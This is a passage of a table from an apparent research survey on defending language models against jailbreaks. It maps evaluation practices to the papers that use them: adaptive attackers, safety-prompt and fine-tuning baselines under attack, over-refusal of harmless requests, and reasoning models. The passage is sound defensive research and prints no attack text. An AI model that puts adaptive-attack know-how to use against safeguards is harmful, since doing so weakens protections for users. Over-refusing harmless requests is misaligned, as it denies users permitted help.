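| Safety prompt as a rival under attack | Wu and colleagues (RePS); Wang and colleagues |
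| Safety prompt restated at every turn | *DIAL* (no opposing prompts) |
| Fine-tuning as a rival under attack | Wang and colleagues; Ackerman and Panickssery |
| Random vector of equal length | Ball and colleagues |
| Settings chosen without the test attacks | Ding and colleagues; Tan and colleagues; Goyal and Daumé III; Zhao and colleagues |
| Share of inputs moved the wrong way | Le and Le (reworded questions); Tan and colleagues (plain prompts) |
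| Over-refusal | Zhao and colleagues; Bosco and Srinivasan; Li and Kasneci (all on harmless requests without jailbreaks) |
| Quality of answers under opposition | Wu and colleagues (RePS); Herbster and colleagues |
| Conversations under opposition | Herbster and colleagues; *The Assistant Axis* (a few replayed conversations) |
| Adaptive attacker | Sheng and colleagues; Derya and Sunar; Bosco and Srinivasan; *CounterSteer* |
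| Models with 70 billion parameters | Bigelow and colleagues; Herbster and colleagues; *The Assistant Axis* |
| Reasoning models | *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* |
| Automatic judge checked against people | Siu and colleagues (no opposing prompts) |
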